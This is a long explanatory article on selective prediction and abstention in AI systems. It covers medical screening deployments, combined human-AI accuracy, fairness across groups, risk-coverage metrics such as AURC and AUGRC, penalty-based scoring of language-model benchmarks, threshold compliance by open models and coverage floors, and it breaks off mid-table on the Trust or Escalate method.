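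The researchers then lowered the score at which RetCAD would refer a patient. Missed cases fell to 15 and referrals rose to 766, both fewer than with IDx-DR. But they chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on other patients. RetCAD's maker supplied its analyses for free, although the researchers say the company had no influence on the findings.

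### What a rejected image meant in Thailand

Google encountered the same problem when it tried its own retinopathy system in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the clinics could not always provide images of the quality the system required.

The system was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory. In the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the system had been trained on high-quality scans.

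Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease and that the trips were unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs. Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients, so each unnecessary referral took up scarce specialist time.

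*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically. This spared some patients the journey, the missed work and the worry. Only the handling of declined cases had changed, so the system's precision and coverage could have stayed the same.

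However, rejecting an image is sometimes right. About 50 percent of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, according to a figure cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019). The human readers in that study also disagreed about which images were usable, calling anywhere from 3 to 27 percent of them ungradable. A program that rejects a fifth of images is within that range, and the right rejection rate is not obvious.

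A later and larger Thai study reported good accuracy but makes the consequences of declining hard to see. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked the images, with nearly identical specificity. It referred 31.5 percent of patients, but that total includes patients referred for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

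### How newer systems perform

Some newer programs decline almost nobody. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph per eye. The program gave a result for more than 99 percent of participants, with sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent and specificity of 89 to 94 percent.

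Part of this success came from repeated attempts. If the software rejected a photograph, the operator could try three times, then use eye drops and try three more times. In the first trial, about 88 percent of participants needed no drops. But the trials excluded people with blurred vision or vision loss that glasses could not correct, some of whom would probably have been harder to photograph. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, so independent results from ordinary clinics would be more informative.

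Google has checked its own system in everyday use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. The system detected 97.0 percent of severe disease and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of patients without severe disease. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers counted none as clinically important misses.

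Abstention rates still vary widely between programs and places. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) tested the program EyeArt with the same camera model that took nearly all the German photographs, also without eye drops. Only 4 of 1,996 images had to be excluded, whereas IDx-DR rejected the photographs of a quarter of the German patients.

A low abstention rate can also be a fault. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested another program in India on 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, but the program rejected only 4 eyes. It therefore gave results for at least 46 eyes that the graders had judged unreadable. Its coverage was 99.5 percent, but some patients with unreadable photographs may have gone home with a reassuring result when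 they needed an eye doctor. Among the eyes that graders could read, the program found 78.9 percent of the cases that needed a referral.

### Accuracy after a person takes over

If a person handles every declined case, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

Coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy on the declined cases

A developer can easily misjudge how accurate people are on declined cases, because the developer may know only their accuracy on all cases. Declined cases tend to be harder than average for people too.

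Suppose a person gets 198 of the 200 easy cases right in the 1,000-case example, and 640 of the 800 hard ones. That person is right on 83.8 percent of all cases but only 80 percent of the hard ones. If System B answers the easy cases and the person takes the rest, together they get 196 + 640 = 836 right, or 83.6 percent. Putting the person's overall accuracy into the formula would give 86.6 percent. System B would then appear to improve on the person's work by almost three points, when it actually makes the results slightly worse.

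| Who decides | System's right answers | Person's right answers | Whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 838 | 83.8% |
| System A alone | 800 | – | 80% |
| B on easy cases, person on hard ones | 196 | 640 | 83.6% |
| A, with the person taking exactly its 200 mistakes | 800 | 120 | 92% |

B still saves the person 200 cases of work, which may be worth a loss of 0.2 points. The last row shows how much more a good confidence score could help. It assumes that the person correctly answers only 120 of the 200 cases A would get wrong, which is well below their usual accuracy, but all 120 are gains.

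People can also be more accurate than expected on declined cases if they have better information than the system had. An ophthalmologist who widens a patient's pupils and looks into the eye isn't limited to the blurred photograph that the software rejected. The figure to use is therefore the accuracy of the people who will take over, given the information and time they will actually have, or zero if nobody takes over.

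### Why more referrals can make results worse

In 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured the combined accuracy directly in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound examinations of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the cases, with about 14 opinions on each, so the researchers could calculate how often doctors were right on just the cases an AI would decline.

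Doctors and the AI both made more mistakes on cases where the AI was uncertain. But the AI's accuracy fell faster, so the doctors did better only when its confidence was below a certain level. Sending them cases above that level raised the number of errors.

An ordinary risk–coverage curve can't show this turning point because it leaves out what happens to declined cases. Konuk and colleagues therefore added the doctors' errors on referred cases to the AI's errors on the rest, counting both as shares of all patients. The resulting curve falls as the first doubtful cases go to doctors, then rises once doctors receive cases that the AI would have handled better.

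Chow's rule can be extended to give the turning point. Suppose the system has probability p of being right, the person has probability h, and the person's time costs t points. With an error penalty of λ, the system should answer when:

p − λ(1 − p) > h − λ(1 − h) − t

This simplifies to:

p > h − t / (1 + λ)

If we ignore the value of the person's time, the system should answer whenever it is more likely than the person to be right. On the hard cases in the example, System A is right 75.25 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. With a penalty of 3, referring one of those cases gains 0.19 points on average, so it is worthwhile only if the person's time is worth less than that. Reviewers may also not have time for every case worth referring.

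In the ultrasound study, every system that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone, but the best share of cases to refer to the doctors varied. One type of neural network worked best when it answered 60 percent of cases, and another when it answered 95 percent. On images from ultrasound machines not used in the AI's training, combined systems raised the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4 percent over both doctors and AI. They also took 75 percent less of the doctors' time than having doctors assess every patient.

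These gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Konuk and colleagues reported results at the threshold that worked best on the test cases, whereas a hospital would have to choose its threshold in advance. They warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital, where the AI needs to refer more cases. The doctors' opinions also came from a completed study, and a doctor who knows that an AI declined a case as too difficult, or who sees only difficult cases all day, might perform differently.

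### When confident mistakes never reach a doctor

Handing over uncertain cases can't correct the mistakes a system makes with confidence, which may be concentrated in one group of people. In a Stanford AI Lab post about their paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, researchers describe a model they trained to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, so many X-rays that show an effusion also show a drain. A model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid.

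Such a model will confidently clear patients who have an effusion but no drain. These patients most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. Since the model is confident, it doesn't abstain, and their X-rays never reach the doctor who reads the declined cases.

The researchers tested abstention on five datasets and followed the group on which each model did worst. Average accuracy rose reliably on all five as the models abstained more, but the worst group often gained little:

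| Dataset and task | Accuracy for the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour in photographs | Fell |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Gained at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device, pleural effusion | Gained at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Gained at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | Rose slowly, reaching 80% only at very low coverage |

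The 10-point limit leaves out the lowest coverage levels, where too few cases remained for a stable result. The researchers selected the chest X-rays to make the link between drains and effusions even stronger than usual, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

Their mathematical explanation depends on how accurate the model is for a group before it abstains. The margin is the model's confidence, with a minus sign for wrong answers. For many common distributions of the margin, a higher confidence threshold raises a group's accuracy on answered cases if it starts at 50 percent or more and lowers it otherwise. The next table shows this for three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same spread. The system answers only when its confidence is at least one standard deviation above zero.

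| Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage after abstaining | Precision after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the best and worst groups grows from 50 to 66 points. In the 40 percent group, wrong answers outnumber right ones and the system tends to be more confident in them, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the right ones. The system also declines about two thirds of cases in the two weaker groups, compared with 38 percent in the strongest. The weaker groups therefore get worse answers from the system and have to depend on someone else more often.

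Better training can reduce the problem. One method, group DRO, minimizes the model's loss on whichever group it currently handles worst. In the experiments, when groups started with the same accuracy, abstaining improved them at roughly the same rate. But the method requires someone to identify the relevant groups in advance and label every training example with its group. A hospital that had never thought about chest drains would not know to label examples by whether the patient had one.

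*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) takes a different approach that handles many overlapping groups at once, such as older patients, women and older women. It starts with a model that is calibrated overall and whose average prediction within every group matches the actual average. If 30 percent of older women have a disease, for example, the model's average prediction for them should be close to 30 percent. A further procedure then decides when to abstain.

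Casacuberta and Kanade prove that the resulting classifier is highly accurate when it answers and abstains no more often within any group than the best classifier in a chosen comparison set. This limits unnecessary abstention but does not set a fixed minimum coverage for each group. If every classifier in the comparison set has to decline most cases from one group, the new classifier may do so too, and those patients will still depend on a doctor being available. The method also requires the groups to be specified beforehand, and it has been tested only on synthetic data in their work.

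## Which measures show precision and coverage together?

A hospital can't always tell which of two diagnostic programs is better from their precision and coverage alone. In the 1,000-case example, System A has higher coverage and System B has higher precision. Evaluators can settle such a comparison by holding coverage equal, averaging over every level of coverage, or subtracting points for errors.

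| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and coverage as a pair | How a system behaves at its current settings | Often leaves no clear winner |
| Precision at a fixed coverage | Which system makes fewer errors in the same number of answers | The winner can change with the coverage chosen |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | How a system performs across all thresholds | Includes thresholds nobody would use |
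| Score with an error penalty | Which system does better when a mistake has a given cost | The winner can change with the penalty |

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Precision and coverage are enough to rank two systems when one system is higher on both, because that system also scores higher at every error penalty low enough to make it worth using. When one system has higher precision and the other has higher coverage, an evaluator can raise the confidence threshold of the system that answers more until both answer the same number of cases, and then compare their precision.

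At 20 percent coverage, System B has a selective risk of 2 percent. System A's risk at that coverage depends on its confidence score as well as its answers. It would be 1 percent if the score ranked the easy cases first, but 20 percent if it ranked cases at random. The two systems can't be compared at 50 percent coverage because B answered only 200 cases.

A fixed-coverage comparison is easiest to interpret when the methods being compared choose from the same set of answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared a signal from a second model with one based on the answering model's own uncertainty, averaging the results over 15 pairs of models. At almost every level of coverage, the second model's signal gave higher accuracy on both exam questions and school mathematics problems. Both signals filtered the same answers, so the difference in accuracy must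 come from better selection.

According to Ravikumar, calibration figures are also strictly comparable only at equal coverage. On SimpleQA, eight models from 2024 declined to answer between 0.9 and 75.3 percent of the questions.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider a figure such as the risk at 70 percent coverage useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. For comparing methods in general, they want a measure that accounts for every threshold.

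### The area under the risk–coverage curve

The most common such measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. Suppose a system answers five cases. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table shows what happens as the system releases them one at a time in that order.

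| Answers released | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | |
| Errors as a share of released answers | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.197 |
| Errors as a share of all five cases | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The AURC is 0.197. Traub and colleagues proposed a revision called AUGRC, the area under the *generalized* risk–coverage curve, which is 0.16 here. Both use the same errors, but AURC divides them by the number of answers released so far, while AUGRC divides them by the total number of cases.

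They object that AURC gives too much weight to a system's most confident mistakes. If the first answer is wrong, the selective risk at that point is 100 percent. This figure is based on a single answer, but it counts as much in the average as the risk among all the answers together. With 1,000 cases, a mistake at the top of the ranking adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a mistake in the middle. It adds only twice as much to AUGRC, because the system releases the top answer at every level of coverage and the middle one at about half of them.

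This can make a worse ranking look better. Each ranking in the next table has three right answers and two wrong ones, so there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A good confidence score puts the right answer first in as many pairs as possible.

| Order, most confident first | Pairs with the right answer first | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 5 of 6 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
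| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 3 of 6 | 0.497 | 0.24 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 2 of 6 | 0.413 | 0.28 |

The last order gets the fewest pairs right and has the worst AUGRC, but its AURC is better than the AURC of the order above it, which starts with a mistake. These two orders also show why a comparison at one level of coverage can mislead. The last order has the lower risk after one answer (0 percent, compared with 100 percent) but the higher risk after three (67 percent, compared with 33 percent).

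Traub and colleagues found a real example in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A few confident mistakes out of 446 caused this, and those photographs were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so the classifier may not have been at fault. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores across six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, although a change in the ranking doesn't by itself show which ranking is right.

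AUGRC also has a simple formula. If a is the system's accuracy when it answers everything, and q is the share of pairs with the right answer first, then:

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

This is half the chance that, of two cases drawn at random, the system gets both wrong or is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. (The formula measures the exact area under a line joining the points, so with only five cases it gives 0.12 for the first order instead of 0.16. With many cases the difference disappears.)

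Both areas separate System A's possible confidence scores well:

| System A's confidence score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers first (ideal) | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Easy cases first | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Random order | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Wrong answers first | 0.522 | 0.180 |

The first two scores, which were almost tied at 20 percent coverage, are far apart over the whole curve.

However, an area doesn't show how many cases a system actually answers, and it combines accuracy and ranking into one number. A system that was right on only 55 percent of cases but ranked them perfectly would have an AUGRC of 0.1, the same as System A with a random ranking. An area also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. When some levels of risk or coverage don't matter, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over the rest of the curve.

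AURC's heavy weighting of confident mistakes might suit a hospital that plans to accept only a program's most confident answers, because those are the only mistakes it will see. But the risk at the hospital's chosen coverage would measure the danger more directly.

### Why "I don't know" gives one point

To draw a curve of precision against coverage, an evaluator needs an answer and a confidence score for every case, including those the system would decline. A language model that either answers or writes "I don't know" supplies neither for the cases it declines. The evaluator can still calculate the model's coverage and precision, but these give only one point on the graph. The replies don't show which answers the model would drop next if it answered fewer questions. Ravikumar recommends that new benchmarks collect a confidence score for each question.

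The confidence can also come from outside the model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had a language model break each scientific claim or question into conditions. A separate model then estimated how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition, so the researchers could vary a threshold and trace a full curve.

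The six language models tested differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially at moderate coverage. For these tasks, deciding when to answer mattered more than which model was used. However, the curve describes the whole system, not how well any of the language models can identify its own likely errors.

### Scoring with a penalty

A penalized score needs only the single point. With an error penalty of λ, the average scores per case in the 1,000-case example are:

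System A: 0.8 − 0.2λ

System B: 0.196 − 0.004λ

System A, answering only the easy cases: 0.198 − 0.002λ

The formulas give the same break-even point as before, and B leads A only when the penalty λ exceeds about 3.1. If A answered only the easy cases, it would beat B at every penalty. A's full score reaches zero at a penalty of 4 and B's at 49, because A gives 4 right answers for every wrong one and B gives 49. Once a system's score falls below zero, a user would do better to ignore it.

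If one model gives both more right and more wrong answers than another, their ranking reverses at some penalty λ for wrong answers. Che and colleagues rescored published results from four groups of models and found eight such reversals at penalties below 2.3. They consider two of these reversals informative, at λ = 0.041 and λ = 0.834. The first matches OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. At the second, a model with 16 percent accuracy overtakes one with 39 percent, which matches the results for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience.

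A leaderboard with a penalty of 1 ranks the more cautious model first in both comparisons, but with a penalty of 0.5 it would do so only in the first. The choice of penalty can therefore change which model ranks first.

Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards publish scores over a range of penalties for wrong answers, so that readers can find the ranking that fits how much an error matters to them. Ravikumar rescored the eight models' SimpleQA results at penalties of 1 and 2. The table shows scores per hundred questions for four of the models, with an added column for a penalty of 0.5.

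| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| A model that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75 percent of the questions and got only 23 percent of its answers right. It still ranks first of the eight models at a penalty of 2, because all of them lose points by answering and it answered only a quarter of the questions. The last row shows that a model that declined everything would beat all eight at penalties of 1 and 2, so none of them was worth consulting on these questions at those penalties. The strongest current models are far more precise, so they have this problem only at higher penalties.

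Scoring the same replies under a range of penalties is no substitute for a risk–coverage curve, because a model told of a high penalty might have declined more often. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before answering, deliberately accepts this limitation. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without disclosing the penalty to the products, because it is meant to measure how cautious they are when customers use them.

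Rankings can also depend on how heavily abstentions are penalized. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) compared two sizes of an image-reading model on drone photographs of power lines. The smaller model almost never missed a defect but raised many false alarms. If abstentions carried no penalty, it ranked above the larger one once a missed defect counted more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. If each abstention counted as much as a false alarm, because a person had to check the photograph, that threshold rose to 2.7.

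Both figures apply to a test set in which 37.9 percent of the cases had defects. If only 1 percent did, a missed defect would have to be about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm before the smaller model was the better choice. A range of penalties is useful only to readers whose mix of cases resembles the test set's.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach known as an *open rubric*. The prompt includes a threshold t and the scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 are equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer when a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0.

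An open rubric is fairer than a hidden penalty, since a model can't adapt to a rule it hasn't been given. If the model follows the rule, an evaluator could also ask the same questions at several thresholds and plot the coverage and precision at each, instead of measuring only a single point.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored less than it would have by declining every question.

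*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that stated penalties for wrong answers had a weak effect. Models kept answering as the penalty rose, so their scores became strongly negative. When the researchers applied the optimal threshold to the models' stated confidence, scores improved on a set of very hard questions.

Offering a reward for abstaining seems to work better. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on 14,267 factual questions. At every reward size tested, a stated reward for abstaining lowered the share of the models' given answers that were wrong. Adding guidance about when to abstain lowered that share by a further 2 to 6 percentage points, and the models still gave 81 to 93 percent of the answers they would have got right.

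### Do open models obey a stated threshold?

A model that abstains more when it sees a scoring rule may be following the rule or only reacting to the mention of abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tried to separate these explanations. In the main test, Moon gave factual questions, with and without the scoring rule, to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of their training. Some prompts also included the line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

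| Average share of questions declined | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it slightly lowered abstention in both rows. Abstention had little room to rise in the second row, but plenty in the first.

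Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5 percent of the questions on average, and one broke it on 40 percent. All 12 scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than a model that declines everything.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To check this, Moon showed them their own answers with a stated probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Some models gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test doesn't isolate their ability to apply a rule. Even so, poor estimates of their own accuracy can't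 be the whole explanation.

Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 points. These results may not hold for the largest commercial models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

Training a model to follow thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it on others. It answered 31 percent of the questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking it to keep replies short raised its coverage at 0.75 from 1 percent to more than 93 percent. Training on four thresholds made coverage fall steadily as the threshold rose, but the request for short replies still undid the model's caution.

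Applying the threshold outside the model gives more control. Moon had the 12 models answer every question and then judge whether each answer was correct. Moon adjusted these judgements to match the models' real accuracy and released only the answers whose adjusted judgements were above the threshold. Average coverage fell from 46 percent at a threshold of 0.5 to 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9.

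At 0.5 this clearly beat asking the models to abstain, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. The adjustment also needs questions with known answers, and it didn't always work on new ones. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining every question.

An evaluator who uses an open rubric should test at least two thresholds and report how coverage changes between them. With a single threshold, a high abstention rate could reflect the wording of the prompt. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, misjudges what it knows or fails to follow the rule.

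### How few answers widen the uncertainty

Low coverage leaves fewer answers from which to estimate precision. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, for three systems with the same measured precision.

| Right answers | Measured precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 196 of 200 (System B) | 98% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
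| 980 of 1,000 | 98% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

System B's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5 percent, so the penalty at which it stops being worth using, measured at 49, could be as low as 19 or as high as 127. System A got 198 of the easy cases right and B got 196, but a difference of two answers is too small to show that A would do better on new easy cases.

A perfect record can be even more misleading. If a system makes no errors in n answers, a rough upper limit for its error rate is 3/n. For 50 answers, that limit is about 6 percent, and a system with that error rate would still get all 50 right about once in 22 tries.

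Rankings can be uncertain even when no system abstains. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much chance could have affected a February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. The 80 percent intervals for the ranks of both leading models ran from first to sixth, and those for two models tied for ninth ran from fifth to 21st. A comparison of precision among systems that declined most of the tasks would rest on even fewer results.

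Risk estimates at the left end of a risk–coverage curve are unreliable because they rest on few answers. At 1 percent coverage, a test of 1,000 cases yields ten answers, and a single mistake changes the measured risk by ten percentage points. To support a claim of less than 1 percent error, a system needs about 300 answers without a mistake. At 5 percent coverage, the evaluator has to present about 6,000 cases to get that many answers.

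## What does a minimum coverage requirement achieve?

A system can still decline most of its cases when its developer reports precision and coverage together. A *coverage floor* limits this by requiring the system to answer at least a set share of its cases. A floor of c caps abstentions at 1 − c, so a system with a 70 percent floor may decline at most 30 percent of its cases.

Pugnana and colleagues distinguish two problems that a designer can set. In the *bounded-improvement* problem, the designer fixes the highest tolerable error rate r and seeks as many answers as possible:

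maximize coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ r

In the *bounded-abstention* problem, the designer fixes the floor c and seeks as few errors as possible:

minimize selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ c

A bank that uses a system to score loan applications, for example, needs a coverage floor of 70 percent if its staff can review only 30 percent of applications by hand. If bad loans are the main worry, the bank can limit the error rate instead and use the resulting coverage to plan how many reviewers to hire. Each approach controls only one quantity, so a high floor may let in many errors, and a strict error limit may leave almost no answers.

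### Fixing the error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early method for the first problem. They preferred an error limit to a penalty for not answering because the right penalty is often hard to set, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver.

Their method starts with a trained classifier and a sample of labelled cases. It sorts the cases by the classifier's confidence and searches for the lowest acceptable threshold. At each threshold it tries, it counts the answers and errors and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which allows more answers. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 cases takes 13 steps.

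The bound allows for luck in the sample. If the classifier made k errors in n answers, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability:

P(at most k errors in n answers, if the true rate is b) = δ / number of steps

System A made 2 errors on the 200 easy cases in the 1,000-case example, a measured error rate of 1 percent. With a single threshold and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its true error rate is about 3.1 percent, so this sample could not support a 2 percent target.

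Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true error rate is no higher than the bound it returns. They set δ at 0.001 and tested the method with the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. With a 2 percent error target, ResNet-50 answered 59.4 percent of the test images and was wrong on 1.9 percent of those. When only the first guess counted, coverage fell to 25.9 percent at the same target.

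These networks are now of historical interest, but the procedure works with any classifier that produces a confidence score. Its guarantee applies to the bound it returns, which can be higher than the target if no threshold met the target, so a user has to compare the two.

Pugnana and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 selective methods in their 2024 benchmark. It worked well for loose error limits but often failed for strict ones. When the limit was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class, the best method's error rate averaged about a third of the limit, and the worst method's averaged nearly three times the limit.

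### Fixing the floor

For the second problem, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built the floor into training. Their network has one output that classifies an image and another that decides whether to release the classification. Training minimizes:

selective risk + w × max(0, c − coverage)²

The weight w was 32 in the experiments. With a floor of 70 percent, coverage of 60 percent adds 32 × 0.1², or 0.32, to the loss. Coverage above the floor adds nothing. A third output classifies every training image, because otherwise the network would learn from only part of the data before it had developed useful features.

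Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exam to argue for training a network for a particular minimum coverage. The exam has one question on each of ten topics, and students must choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten, and Alice will probably get the higher grade. The example also shows a weakness of minimum coverage requirements, because Alice meets a 50 percent minimum even though she skipped half of the topics.

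The penalty alone didn't keep coverage on target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 70 percent coverage answered 77.3 percent of the test images, and one trained for 95 percent answered only 91.0 percent. An ordinary network with its threshold set on the training images missed by more, answering 60.2 percent when the target was 70.

The remedy was to reset the threshold after training, using images the network had not seen. For a floor of 70 percent, the developer picks the threshold that 70 percent of those images clear. The images need no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. With n images, coverage on new cases from the same source should be within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where:

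ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.9 percentage points. After this adjustment, SelectiveNet's error rate at 70 percent coverage was 0.32 percent, compared with 0.42 percent for the ordinary network.

SelectiveNet is also outdated now. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no significant difference in error rate between most of them, but SelectiveNet was among those that sometimes did significantly worse than the best. Resetting the threshold worked better, since most methods missed their coverage targets only slightly. On datasets with more than two classes, four methods never fell more than 2 points short. A developer can therefore meet an overall coverage minimum fairly easily on familiar data.

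### What a floor does to System B

System B answers only the 200 easy cases and gets 196 right. Under a 50 percent minimum coverage requirement, it has to answer 300 hard cases as well. If it gets 60 percent of those right, it has 196 + 180 = 376 right answers out of 500, and its precision falls from 98 to 75.2 percent.

The next table compares B with System A at the same coverage, assuming that A answers easy cases first and chooses among the hard ones at random. The last three columns give the scores at three error penalties.

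| | Right | Wrong | Precision | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B without a floor | 196 | 4 | 98% | 192 | 184 | 160 |
| B with a 50% floor | 376 | 124 | 75.2% | 252 | 4 | −740 |
| A at 50% coverage | 424 | 76 | 84.8% | 348 | 196 | −260 |

The minimum coverage requirement revealed B's weakness on hard cases, though it did not improve B. Anyone comparing the two systems can now see that A is more accurate at equal coverage.

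A minimum coverage requirement is useful in a test whatever the penalty for mistakes, but it can do harm when applied to a system in use. The requirement makes B give 300 more answers, 180 right and 120 wrong, so it lowers B's score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

### Guaranteeing agreement with people

Language-model judges show why an error limit alone is not enough. Developers often have a model compare two responses and pick the one people would prefer, because asking people about every pair would be too slow. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let such a judge answer only when they could guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

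"Trust or Escalate" estimates a judge model's confidence by prompting it several times with different examples of human preferences and checking how much its verdicts agree. To set the confidence threshold, it uses about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The threshold starts very high and is lowered step by step, stopping before the upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people exceeds the chosen limit. A cheap model judges each new pair first. If it isn't confident enough, a stronger model tries, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

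The table shows results for pairs of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement. The last column gives the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which the judge reached the target.

| Method | Coverage | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
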